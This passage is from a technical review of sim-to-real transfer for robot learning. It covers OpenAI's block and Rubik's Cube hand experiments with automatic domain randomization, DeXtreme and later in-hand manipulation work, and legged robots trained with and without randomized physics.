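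On the real hand, the median was 13 with memory and 3.5 without it. A third version, which also had no memory in the network that estimated future rewards during training, had a median of 3. Policies without memory often got stuck until time ran out. These results are weaker evidence than the simulated comparison. The ten trials with memory were the same ones as in the ablation table, and the researchers tested the other policies at different times, so repairs between tests may have changed the hand. Even if the hand stayed the same, a difference as large as the one between 13 and 3.5 would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

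Andrychowicz and colleagues also used the policy's memory state to predict whether a simulated block was larger or smaller than average. After the policy had handled the block for five seconds, their predictions were right in 80% of cases. Guessing would be right half the time, and no block differed from the normal size by more than 5%.

The network's memory therefore contained information about a hidden property of its world, though nobody had trained it to report one. The network may not have used that information. Fingers rest farther apart on a larger block, and the memory might hold a trace of their positions that has no effect on the next movement. Changing the memory state and watching how the hand responded would test this more directly. *Learning Dexterity*, a set of slides about the project by Paino, Petron and colleagues (2019), describes the combination of varied environments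 and memory as "meta-learning", meaning that the policy learns during training how to learn about each new world.

### Drops, screw holes and a sphere

The hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist downward. The researchers trained another policy with that joint locked, starting from the original policy because training from scratch had gone badly. On the real hand, the new policy reached a median of 28.5 turns, and its worst trial reached 9. Locking the wrist made almost no difference in simulation (an average of 44.2 turns locked and 43.4 unlocked), so the problem was hardly visible there. The improvement on the real hand is promising but uncertain, because the two sets of trials took place at different times and chance alone would produce such a difference about one time in six.

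Some trials ended soon after they began. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the policy may have misjudged some property of the hand or block before it had enough experience. The scores don't require that explanation, though. If each attempt had the same 5% chance of failure, about two trials in ten would end before the fifth success, and three of the ten did.

In other trials, an edge of the block caught in a screw hole. The simulated hand had no screw holes, which was another structural error. The small random forces could nudge the block in any direction but not hold an edge in place.

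The researchers also continued training the block policy on an eight-sided prism, using the randomization ranges chosen for the block. The median number of consecutive successful rotations was 30 in simulation and 5 on the robot, where the best run reached 27. OpenAI called this high performance. The result shows that the ranges were useful for a second shape, but a typical run was much shorter than with the block.

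With a sphere, the hand managed only a few turns in a row. The team had not randomized any parameters for rolling, which matters far more for a ball than for a block. They also suspected that a ball is more sensitive to small flaws in the hand, such as the screw holes. They tested neither explanation. If rolling was the problem, they could randomize settings the simulator already had, but accounting for flaws in the hand would require changing its model.

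One failure came from a timing bug rather than the hand. An engineer kept getting better results than his colleagues with the same policy, and the team eventually found that his faster laptop was masking the bug. Everyone's results improved once they fixed it. The policy had trained with random delays, but evidently these did not cover the delay the bug caused.

### Sensors that a simulator can imitate

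The Shadow hand has touch sensors in its fingertips, but the policy did not use them. Each sensor measures the pressure of a fluid in a small balloon. Pressing on the fingertip raises the pressure, but the reading also depends on the weather, the temperature and the shape of the contact. A simulator can easily determine whether a finger is touching the block, but reproducing these readings would have been much harder, and a policy trained on unrealistic readings could have learned to rely on them. The researchers also kept the joint-angle sensors from the policy because those sensors were noisy and hard to calibrate.

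Motion capture took their place. Its 16 cameras located the fingertip markers to within a fraction of a millimeter, and the simulator could imitate its output by adding a little noise and occasional missing readings. This choice of sensors narrowed the reality gap before any randomization began. Andrychowicz and colleagues list it among the reasons for their success, alongside randomization, memory and large-scale training. The ablations do not measure its contribution, since every policy had the same kinds of input.

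OpenAI concluded that a robot can manipulate real objects without touch sensing. The experiment supports this when tracking cameras surround the hand and the object's position is always available. It does not show that touch sensing would be useless, and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes which tasks need it as an open question.

Later researchers often made touch easier to simulate by discarding most of the signal. *Rotating without Seeing* (2023) reduced each sensor's reading to contact or no contact, then adjusted the simulated threshold until the simulated sensors behaved like the real ones. In *Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* (2026), even such simple signals differed, with contacts beginning and ending at noticeably different times in simulation and on the hardware. The researchers had the real hand tap and slide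 along a known surface, replayed the movements in simulation and tuned the simulated sensors to match.

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) simulates touch in more detail, with 600 sensors across five fingertips. The program estimates the force on each sensor from its distance to the object's surface. Even so, the researchers identified touch sensing as one of the three main sources of the gap between simulation and reality, along with contact physics and the motors.

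Only eight of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey used a policy that read real touch sensors on the hand, and hardly any of those sensors were high-resolution. The ORCA hand has touch-sensitive fingertips, but its designers left touch out of their reinforcement learning because it was too complicated to model accurately.

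## Solving a Rubik's Cube with automatically widened randomization

OpenAI chose the randomization ranges for its 2018 block policy by hand, over months of trial and error with the real robot. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI's Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated this step with automatic domain randomization (ADR), an algorithm that starts with a single simulated world and widens the ranges as the policy improves. They used it to train the same Shadow hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. In ten trials on the real robot, their best policy undid a full scramble twice and at least half of the scramble six times.

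### Testing the edge of each range

Every randomized feature of the simulator, such as the cube's size or the hand's friction, has a setting λ, which the training program draws uniformly between a lower and an upper bound:

$$\lambda_i\sim U(\phi_i^L,\ \phi_i^H)$$

At first, both bounds of each setting equal the value that matches the engineers' measurements of the real robot, so every episode takes place in the same simulated environment. After that, about half of the episodes are ordinary training, with every setting drawn from its current range. The other half test a bound. ADR picks one setting at random, fixes it at its lower or upper bound, draws the others as usual and counts how many goals the policy reaches in a row, up to 50. Once ADR has 240 counts for the same bound, it averages them. If the average is 20 or more, it moves the bound outward by 0.02, and if the average is 10 or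 less, it moves the bound inward by the same amount. Otherwise the bound stays where it is. In every case, ADR then discards the counts and starts collecting new ones for that bound.

The simulated cube has an edge of 57e^(0.15λ) mm, so λ = 0 gives the normal size of 57 mm. The table shows the upper bound on λ over four rounds of 240 tests. The averages are invented.

| Average successes at the bound | Change | New upper bound for λ | Largest cube |
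|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | wider | 0.02 | 57.17 mm |
| 15 | none | 0.02 | 57.17 mm |
| 21 | wider | 0.04 | 57.34 mm |
| 9 | narrower | 0.02 | 57.17 mm |

By the end of training, the cube's edge length ranged from 49 to 66 mm. Raising the upper bound from 57 to 66 mm takes 49 steps, or nearly 12,000 test episodes. For the block, ADR reached a range of about 16% in either direction, compared with the 5% people chose in 2018.

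Akkaya and colleagues summarize the breadth of all d ranges in one number, the entropy:

$$\mathcal H=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\big)$$

A range of width 1 adds nothing to the sum, and doubling every range raises the entropy by 0.69. Entropy is only a rough guide because a unit of λ represents a different amount of change for different features. A width of 1 corresponds to a 16% change in the cube's size but a 2.7-fold change in the robot's friction.

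Widening the ranges gradually also speeds up training. The researchers took the ranges that ADR had reached at four stages and trained policies from scratch with each set held fixed. These policies all learned more slowly than one trained with ADR, and the wider the fixed ranges were, the more slowly they learned. The researchers ran this comparison only in simulation.

ADR can widen only the parameters that a simulator has, as Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge. To stand in for missing effects, they created a second network with random weights at the start of each episode and blended its commands with the policy's:

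$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{random}}$$

ADR also controlled the range of α. The random network's commands depend on where the fingers and cube are, so it disturbs the hand in a consistent way throughout an episode, as a real mechanical fault might. The researchers had also tried training the second network to make the policy fail, but random networks prepared policies better for unfamiliar simulations. They attribute this to the random networks' greater variety.

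### The block on a changed hand

To measure the effect of the wider ranges, the researchers returned to the block-turning task. They ran each policy ten times on the real hand and 500 times in simulation, where they always used the hand-set ranges. The table gives the average number of successful turns in a row and the failure rate on the real hand.

| Policy | Entropy | Simulation | Real hand | Failures per attempted turn |
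|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original tests | – | 43.4 | 18.8 | 5% |
| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | – | 33.8 | 4.0 | 20% |
| Hand-set ranges, 14 days | −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 27% |
| ADR, 15 hours | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 42% |
| ADR, 4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 24% |
| ADR, 14 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 7% |
| ADR, months | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 6% |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 2% |

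The 2018 policy did far worse when the team ran it again. By then they had put more rubber on the fingertips, moved some cables inside the fingers, enlarged a pulley in the wrist and set new limits on the motors' force. Nobody tested which change caused the drop. The simulator had also changed, which explains the lower simulated score. A policy trained on varied friction and motor strength was evidently still sensitive to the details of one particular hand.

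The fair test of ADR compares the two policies trained for 14 days, which had the same network, training settings and computing power and differed only in how their randomization ranges were set. ADR raised the score on the real robot from 2.7 to 13.3. The ADR policy had the longer run in about 88 of the 100 pairs of trials, and a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time if the policies were equally good. In simulation, the hand-set policy scored slightly higher because the tests used the same ranges it had trained on, so its simulated score did not predict its failure on the robot.

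The hand-set ranges dated from 2018, and the team had not retuned them for the altered hand. The comparison shows that ADR can save engineers from retuning, but not that it outperforms freshly tuned ranges. The 2018 policy had scored 18.8 when its ranges were freshly tuned.

The score of 32.0 is harder to interpret. The two best policies trained for months on more computers, while the team changed the network, the simulator and the training settings, so wider ranges were only one of their advantages. Akkaya and colleagues also point out that 32.0 is almost double the original 18.8, but with ten trials each, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. The two policies also ran on different versions of the hand.

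### What the cameras needed

OpenAI again used a separate vision network. For the cube, this network also had to estimate how far each face had turned. Akkaya and colleagues trained versions with and without visual randomization and tested each on simulated and real images.

| Training | Orientation error, simulated | Orientation error, real | Position error, simulated | Position error, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
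| Random appearance | 6.52° | 7.81° | 2.63 mm | 6.47 mm |
| Fixed appearance | 3.95° | 128.83° | 2.97 mm | 69.40 mm |

Guessing orientations at random would give an average error of about 126°, so the network trained on a fixed appearance had learned nothing about orientation that it could use on a real image. It was more accurate in simulation than the network trained with randomization, but the vision network needed randomization to work on real images.

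The network in the first row was trained with hand-set ranges. ADR instead widened the visual ranges whenever more than 70% of test images met a set of accuracy targets. With ADR, the real errors fell only slightly, to 7.48° and 6.24 mm. Automatic widening therefore made much less difference to vision than to turning the block.

### Forty-three steps in a row

A Rubik's Cube is harder to handle than a block partly because a misaligned face keeps the neighboring faces from turning. The hand turned only the top face, so it flipped the whole cube whenever a different face needed turning. A separate program planned the sequence of turns and flips.

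Every trial used the same scramble, with 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. The researchers gave the hand a solved cube to scramble, which is as hard for the fingers as solving a scrambled one and avoids setup mistakes. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one step or completed 50 steps. In most tests, cameras tracked the cube's position and orientation, while sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. For the tests in the last row of the table, the cameras supplied these angles too, and the researchers cut a corner off each center sticker so that the network could detect the face's orientation. Motion capture located the fingertips in every test.

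| Policy | Average steps | Half scramble (22 steps) | Full scramble (43 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, 2 weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, 2 weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The matched comparison, between the first two rows, is inconclusive. Neither policy came near half a scramble, and a difference like the one between 1.8 and 3.8 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The policies that did well had months of extra training and many changes along the way. Over the whole project, training on the cube used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. ADR was part of a system that could sometimes solve the cube, but these trials do not show how much it contributed.

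The best policy's ten scores were 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13 and 5. The trial that scored 42 ended one step short of the full scramble, and the two that scored 22 only just counted as half. Overall, the policy failed at about 3% of the steps it attempted. At a constant failure rate of 3%, it would complete 22 steps in a row about half the time and 43 steps a little over a quarter of the time, close to the results in the table. Completing 43 steps in nine trials out of ten would require a failure rate of about 0.25%. The success rates in the table are rough because there were only ten trials, and the 95% confidence interval for the full scramble runs from 3% to 56%. The scramble was also hard, since almost every position of a Rubik's Cube needs fewer than 26 quarter turns.

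### Gloves, a toy giraffe and an erased memory

Akkaya and colleagues also interfered with the real hand while it worked by putting a rubber glove on it, strapping some of its fingers together, covering it with a blanket, and poking the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. They report that the policy still managed several turns and flips under each condition, but they did not count its successes. OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019), says that most turns and flips succeeded, though the hand performed below its usual level. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* reported that the hand solved the cube with the glove on, with fingers bound, and with the giraffe prodding it, which neither of OpenAI's accounts says.

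The policy had not trained with a glove or straps, so these tests show some robustness. They are not evidence of adaptation, because a policy that always moved in the same cautious way might handle a glove just as well. The researchers looked for adaptation in simulation instead.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials for each test and timed successive flips of the cube. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds, and failures were most common at the start. The average times include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, the hardest simulations would gradually have dropped out of the average, and even a policy that learned nothing would have appeared to speed up.

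After the 10th and the 30th flip, they disturbed the trial in one of three ways:

- They erased the policy's memory and left the world unchanged. The next flip took longer, and then the times fell again.
- They redrew all the physical parameters and left the memory alone. The policy slowed down and recovered in the same way, but it failed more often than after losing its memory, presumably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics.
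- They disabled a random joint. The failure rate jumped and then gradually fell. It never quite reached the rate of a policy that had dealt with a broken joint from the beginning, and that policy in turn never did as well as one with an intact hand.

Erasing the policy's memory gives the clearest evidence for adaptation because nothing else about the situation changes, and the policy had to rebuild information it had been using. Part of what it lost may have been the cube's speed rather than knowledge of the physics, since the policy does not receive speeds as inputs and has to work them out from memory. The first flip in each trial was also slow because the cube started in a random, often awkward position. A flip after a memory reset was faster than that first flip because the cube already lay well in the hand.

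Akkaya and colleagues also repeated the 2018 test of predicting hidden parameters from the policy's memory state. At the start of a trial, the predictions were no better than guesses. Within a few seconds, they were right more than 80% of the time for the cube's size but only 50 to 60% for its mass. The researchers suggest that the policy stores information that matters for the task, and that mass matters less when the hand turns a cube carefully. The block policy, which tosses the block to flip it, stored more information about mass.

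Policies trained on wider ranges stored more information about size. After 4.8 seconds, size predictions were right 68% of the time for the block policy with the narrowest ranges and 83% of the time for one of the policies trained for months. The policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, so the range may not be the only reason for the difference. The 2018 experiment had left open whether the policy uses this information, and the erased-memory test makes it more likely that it does. A direct comparison with a memoryless policy trained by ADR would have helped, but Akkaya and colleagues do not report one.

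The evidence for adaptation on the real robot is only suggestive. According to OpenAI, the hand is much more likely to fail in its first few steps, while it is still adjusting to the physical world. Half of the camera-only trials ended after three or four steps, and the others all lasted at least 17. But when the cube had sensors, only one of the best policy's ten trials ended before the 13th step. Every trial also followed the same sequence, so an awkward move near the beginning would produce early failures too.

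### Disputes over the result

The announcement drew criticism within days. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called the work impressive but said that OpenAI had mischaracterized it as solving the cube. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports that he also objected to the low success rate on the hardest scrambles, the sensors inside the cube, and the lack of tests with other objects. Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, replied that the team had weaker results without the sensors and that the vision network was the limiting factor. Marcus said that the success rate for a full scramble without sensors was zero, which Zaremba denied.

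None of the ten camera-only attempts in the published trials completed the full scramble, which is consistent with Marcus's claim. These failures do not prove that the system could never do it, because a policy that succeeded one time in five would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

Roboticists were more concerned with generality. Marcin Andrychowicz of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that few objects are much more complicated than a Rubik's Cube, and that he expected the same approach to bring robots into wide use. Dmitry Berenson of the University of Michigan disagreed. He called the block and the cube isolated tasks that had each needed a great deal of engineering, and doubted that a simulator could cover the variety of a real job such as cleaning, with its different mops, spills and floors. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT objected to learning each skill largely from scratch,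 since a person who has never whipped anything with a spoon does not have to relearn how to move an arm. Liang and Kurenkov, in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, judged that the method was largely the same as the previous year's, apart from ADR.

How much credit ADR deserves also depends on how accurate the simulator had to be. An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that accuracy still mattered, although OpenAI says that ADR removes the need for an accurate model of the real world. In the 2018 simulator, the two end joints of each finger bent by about the same amount at once, whereas on the real hand the joint nearer the palm bends first. The team added a tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers and recalibrated them, then trained a policy in each simulator and tested both on a real cube with most of its movements locked. The average number of face turns rose from 4.8 with the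 old simulator to 14.3 with the new one.

The simulated cube's faces jammed too easily when its pieces were perfectly square, so the team beveled every edge by 1.4 mm. They matched its friction and other physical properties only roughly to those of a real cube and left the rest to ADR. ADR could vary the simulated friction, but the engineers had to correct structural errors, such as the missing tendon, themselves.

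### A cheaper hand and a second simulator

The *DeXtreme* project tested whether ADR would work outside OpenAI's laboratory. Handa and colleagues used the four-fingered Allegro Hand, which costs about a tenth as much as the Shadow hand and has a motor at each joint instead of tendons. They trained in Isaac Gym, which models contact differently from OpenAI's simulator, and kept OpenAI's tolerance of 0.4 radians.

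Their version of ADR ran 16,384 simulated hands on each graphics processor and used 40% of them to test the edges of the randomization ranges. It began with modest ranges instead of a single environment. During training, the range for the cube's friction widened from 0.3 to 0.9 times its normal value to 0.01 to 1.6 times, and the maximum chance that a reading of the cube's position arrived late rose from 5% to 47%. The ranges for the cube's size and mass stayed fixed because the simulator could not change those properties during a run. The researchers also replaced some of the cube's position readings with random ones, because their real vision system occasionally made large errors when fingers hid the cube.

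Robots vary from day to day, so Handa and colleagues ran three sets of ten trials for each policy, each set on a different day. The table gives the mean number of consecutive successes, with the median in brackets.

| Policy | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 27.8 (14.0) | 26.6 (20.5) | 20.8 (12.0) |
| Hand-set ranges | 14.8 (14.5) | 11.9 (9.5) | 10.0 (9.5) |

Over all 30 trials, the averages were 25.1 with ADR and 12.2 with hand-set ranges. Much of the difference came from a few very long runs, the longest reaching 112. A randomly chosen ADR trial was longer than a randomly chosen trial of the other policy about 63% of the time, and a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time if the policies were equally good. The policy with hand-set ranges often got stuck with the cube in one position, while the ADR policy could free it.

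A cube spinning past its target could briefly register as a success, so the researchers ran the ADR policy again and counted a success only if the cube stayed within the tolerance for ten readings in a row. The policy averaged 21.0, 20.1 and 16.6 successes in the three sets, although it had never trained to hold the cube still.

OpenAI's best block policy averaged higher, at 32.0. Handa and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including OpenAI's more precise motion capture, its wider training ranges and a fault in their own robot. However, their policy trained for only two and a half days, compared with months for OpenAI's.

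*DeXtreme* lists things that went wrong or surprised the team, presented as experience rather than the results of controlled tests. In most of the real trials, a loose wire in the thumb made one joint work badly, but the policies still achieved long runs. Cables burned, smoke once came out of the hand, and the hand needed a few hours' rest after every 10 to 15 trials. Grip tape left over from another project made the palm so rough that the cube stuck, and the team had to remove the tape. Wide randomization had evidently prepared the policy for a faulty thumb joint but not for that much friction.

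Policies trained with identical randomization ranges but different random seeds performed about equally well in simulation but very differently on the robot. Handa and colleagues suspect that many policies are equally good in the simulator, and that nothing in training selects the ones that suit the real hand. If so, chance partly determines the results of comparisons that use a single training run per method, as OpenAI's matched comparisons did.

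Handa and colleagues also found a weakness in ADR. It tests one bound at a time and draws everything else from the current ranges, so it rarely produces a world in which several features are extreme at once. The order in which the ranges grow can also affect the result, since a policy may get better at handling one feature at the expense of another. They ran a separate copy of ADR on each of their eight processors, which gave them eight sets of ranges and partly made up for this.

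The ADR policies tended to close the fingers around the cube, which hid its lettered faces from all three cameras and made the vision system less reliable. The best policy with hand-set ranges moved a little more smoothly than they did.

### Turning objects in the hand since then

Reinforcement learning in simulation is still the usual way to train a robot hand to reorient objects, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*. ADR has also become a standard baseline. *DexHOT* (2026) explains that later tasks are often harder than OpenAI's because a hand that faces down has to hold on to the object the whole time, whereas an upturned palm keeps it from falling.

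Good results in simulation still do not guarantee good results on a real robot. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) matched its simulator to measurements of the real hardware and also randomized the physics. Even so, its best policy for turning a cube in a real LEAP Hand, another low-cost robot hand, averaged only 2.0 successes in a row over ten trials. That policy was trained on the LEAP Hand alone and did better than one trained to control several kinds of hand. The researchers think that training on many hands limited the multi-hand policy to movements that are safe for all of them.

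Others obtained results on real robots by narrowing the task. The cube in *Closing the Reality Gap* rotates about a single axis chosen in advance, because the hand has few joints. In *PTLD* (2026), the policy reorients an object by touch, without measurements of its current orientation, and reaches several targets in one run. The researchers counted a real attempt as successful within about 30° of the target, compared with 20° in simulation. Working without position measurements is an advance, since many earlier systems depended on motion capture or touch sensors, as *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) points out. These systems can't be ranked against *DeXtreme* by their scores, because their targets, tolerances and sensors differ.

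The most reliable cube turning came from a policy trained without simulation. In *FINGR*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a person steer a 22-joint hand by remote control through 576 turns of a 2 × 2 × 2 cube, then trained a network to imitate the best 435. The network received touch readings and the position of the cube relative to each fingertip. It also learned to predict how the contact forces would change and how the turning layer and fingers would move next. On the real hand, it completed 99% of 300 turns and never dropped the cube. A simpler network trained on the same demonstrations completed 80%.

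The whole system solved ten scrambled cubes out of ten, in about 137 seconds each. Liang and colleagues had made the problem easier than OpenAI's in several ways. A 2 × 2 × 2 cube has fewer pieces, the thumb and middle finger kept a fixed grip while the other fingers turned two of the layers, and the robot put the cube down on a table whenever it needed a new grip. The system located every piece using coded markers on the cube. OpenAI's hand had to flip the cube in its fingers 17 times for a full scramble, and a drop ended the attempt. Still, Liang and colleagues' hand learned to turn a real cube from less than an hour of human demonstrations, without any simulation of friction or backlash.

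## Legged robots that walked without randomization, and some that failed with it

OpenAI's robot hand could barely turn a block when its policy had trained without random physics, but some legged robots have walked using policies trained that way. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot made by Unitree, in a simulator with fixed physics. The policies worked on the real robot without further training. When the researchers changed either of two details of the controller, the policies failed on the robot, even when trained with randomization.

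### A controller built on a rough sketch of a gait

The policy started from a simple reference motion in which the feet rise and fall in smooth curves while the body moves at constant speed. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs swing together, and in a pace, the two legs on the same side do. The reward measured how closely the robot's joints, position and orientation matched the reference. The policy corrected the reference joint angles, and a standard low-level controller converted the corrected angles into torque:

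$$\tau=k_p\,(j_d-j)-k_d\,\dot j$$

Here j is the joint's angle, j_d is the target angle and j̇ is the joint's speed. The gain k_p works like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint toward its target, and k_d damps the movement. Xie and colleagues used a low k_p of 40 Nm per radian.

The policy also received the robot's body velocity. The real robot cannot measure this directly, so a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy readings, estimated it from the motion sensor, the joints and the feet. On the real robot, the researchers updated the joint targets more often than in training and smoothed them to protect the motors.

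Training used 1,600 simulated robots and took six to eight hours on one graphics processor. The masses, delays and motor gains stayed fixed. The policy did add random noise to its actions, as reinforcement learning usually requires for exploration, so training included some recovery from small deviations.

The researchers tested each policy's limits by making one condition at a time harder until the robot could no longer stay balanced for ten seconds. They added weight, weakened the motor gain, delayed the commands, pushed the robot sideways for five seconds and had it walk on slopes. The table gives the most extreme value the policies could handle.

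| Gait | Added mass | Lowest gain (Nm/rad) | Delay | Sideways push | Uphill | Downhill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot, simulated | 9 kg | 27 | 17 ms | 50 N | 11° | 6° |
| Trot, real | 10 kg | 27 | 16 ms | not measured | 4° | 6° |
| Pace, simulated | 20 kg | 23 | 17 ms | 43 N | 13° | 11° |
| Pace, real | 8 kg | 30 | 16 ms | not measured | 4° | 6° |

The simulated figures are averages over three trained policies. The researchers tested only one policy per gait on the hardware, to avoid damaging the robot. The trot's real limits matched its simulated ones except on uphill slopes. The pace's limits dropped much more, and its real payload was less than half the simulated one. The payload tests also differed slightly, because the simulation made the robot's body heavier while the researchers put a box of bricks on top of the real robot.

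The policies, even the one for the pace gait, could tolerate much larger errors in mass and delay than the simulator was likely to contain. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically accurate to within 5%, and the delay on the real robot was usually under 4 ms. However, a policy could pass the test by keeping the robot upright, even if it walked at the wrong speed.

### Two changes that randomization did not repair

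An earlier project had trained the same model of robot to imitate animals and had needed an extra adaptation step on the hardware. Xie and colleagues noticed that, unlike theirs, its policies did not receive the body's velocity and used a stiff motor gain of 220. To test these choices separately, they trained pacing policies without the velocity input and trotting policies with a gain of 160. They went no higher than 160 because higher gains could make the robot unstable.

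They trained each version with and without randomization. The randomized simulations varied mass by up to 20%, inertia by up to 50%, the motor gain by up to 20 Nm per radian and the delay from 0 to 20 ms.

| Policy | Added mass | Delay | Sideways push | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, standard | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | worked |
| Pace, no velocity | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | failed |
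| Pace, no velocity, randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | failed |
| Trot, standard | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | worked |
| Trot, stiff gain | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | failed |
| Trot, stiff gain, randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | failed |

The limits in this table all come from simulation. Randomization greatly increased the policies' tolerance for delay, but the real robot did not need that much. It did not help them carry more weight, even though they had trained with heavier and lighter bodies. The payload limit fell by half for the pace. The apparent drop for the stiff trot is less certain because the three policies trained without randomization differed widely.

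Without velocity feedback, the pacing robot could not control its sideways drift and often fell over. Its joint readings contained only indirect information about the drift, and its network had no memory to compare successive readings. Training with different masses and delays did not supply the missing measurement. The researchers also added sideways pushes during training, but the policies failed on the robot in a similar way. A policy with memory might have estimated the velocity, but this experiment did not include one.

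The stiff trot failed for a different reason. If a joint is 0.1 radians from its expected position, the torque changes by 4 Nm at a gain of 40 and by 16 Nm at a gain of 160. With the soft gain, the joints stayed well short of their targets, so the policy's targets in effect set how hard the joints pushed. With the stiff gain, the joints followed their targets closely, and a foot that landed slightly late caused a much larger error. The real robot sometimes kicked a foot backward when that foot should already have been standing on the ground. Randomization did not make the policy tolerant of such timing errors.

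Xie and colleagues conclude that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. Tests on one robot can establish both claims, but they can't show how often either holds. Randomization was unnecessary for moderate gaits on a robot with well-measured masses and little delay, though the researchers expect a larger reality gap for running and jumping. The cases where it was insufficient involved policies without memory, two particular controller designs and one set of randomization ranges.

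### Slower trots and shorter steps

Adding randomization to the standard trot, which did not need it, lowered the robot's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the hardware. This agrees with the puck calculation, in which the best single response to a wide range of physics was a weaker push.

Randomizing only the delay was more useful. A policy trained with delays of up to 20 ms could handle 32 ms, in simulation and on the real robot, while policies trained without randomized delays failed beyond 17 ms. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend testing in simulation which errors make a policy fail, then randomizing or modeling only those.

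Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) saw similar caution in a small two-legged robot, the Darwin OP2. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Biped Locomotion*, they used measurements of the robot to set the randomization ranges, then trained one policy to work across all of them. It took smaller steps and walked less far than a policy whose behavior depended on three adjustable numbers, which the researchers tuned over 25 trials on the real robot. Only the tuned policy reached the edge of the board, 0.8 meters away. The randomized policy gave up some performance to work across all the ranges, but the tuned policy also had the benefit of real walking data.

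### Motors that the simulator could not imitate

The Laikago's simulator was already accurate enough for walking, but the one Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) started with in *Sim-to-Real* was not. They trained a Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors, and policies from the original simulator made the real robot fall immediately. The simulated motors reached their commanded state more reliably than real ones can, and the simulator delivered commands and sensor readings without delay.

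Tan and colleagues replaced the simulated motor with a model of an electric one:

$$\tau=K_tI,\qquad I=\frac{V-K_t\dot q}{R}$$

V is the supplied voltage, I the current, R the electrical resistance and q̇ the motor's speed. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, so it draws less current as it speeds up. This model was still wrong at high currents, where a real motor's torque levels off. The real robot often sank down or could not lift its feet, although the same controller worked in simulation. The researchers replaced the linear relation between current and torque with a nonlinear one, and the simulated motor's movements matched a real motor's in a test.

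The straight line is an example of structural error. Suppose a motor produces 1, 2 and 2.5 Nm at currents of 1, 2 and 4 units, and a simulator uses τ = KI. With K = 1, the simulator is right at the two lower currents but gives 4 Nm at the highest. With K = 0.625, it is right at the highest current and too weak at the others. The best compromise still leaves an error:

$$\min_K\ \max_I\ \lvert KI-\tau_{\text{real}}(I)\rvert=0.5\ \text{Nm},\qquad\text{at }K=0.75$$

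If the only error were in the value of K, this minimum would be zero, and a wide enough range of K would include the real motor. But randomizing K here produces many different motors, each wrong at some current. Chen and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case because they assume that one of the simulated worlds is the real one. A policy may still work if it tolerates errors of this size, but only a test would show whether it does.

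Tan and colleagues compared three ways of training controllers for the trotting Minitaur robot: in the original simulator, in the original simulator with random pushes, and in an improved simulator with random pushes. They trained 100 controllers each way, then ran the three with the highest simulated returns from each group three times on the robot. Controllers from the original simulator did poorly, with or without random pushes. Those from the improved simulator did about as well on the robot as in simulation. When the simulator left out either the new motor model or the delay, the learned controllers failed on the robot. This comparison used random pushes rather than random masses and friction, but in other tests in the same study, the two had similar effects.

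Randomization helped once the simulator was better. Tan and colleagues set the ranges from their measurements plus small safety margins, with wider ranges for quantities they could only estimate. Controllers trained with randomization had lower average returns across simulated test conditions, but their returns varied less, and they transferred better to the robot. In the best group, all nine runs covered more than three meters without a fall.

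That group received only four sensor readings of the body's tilt. Adding the eight motor angles improved performance in simulation but reduced it on the robot. Tan and colleagues think that with more readings, the real robot is less likely to encounter a combination similar to one from training. Removing inputs helped the Minitaur, but removing velocity made the Laikago fall, so the right inputs depend on the robot and the gait.

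In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) used a network to model motors that are harder to describe with equations. Their four-legged robot, ANYmal, has springs built into its 12 joint drives. They first trained policies with two conventional motor models. One assumed that every motor delivers the commanded torque instantly. The other used the drives' actual control software and measured properties, and took more than a week to tune. Neither policy could take a single step without falling, even though their training included random masses and differed from the successful policy's only in the motor model.

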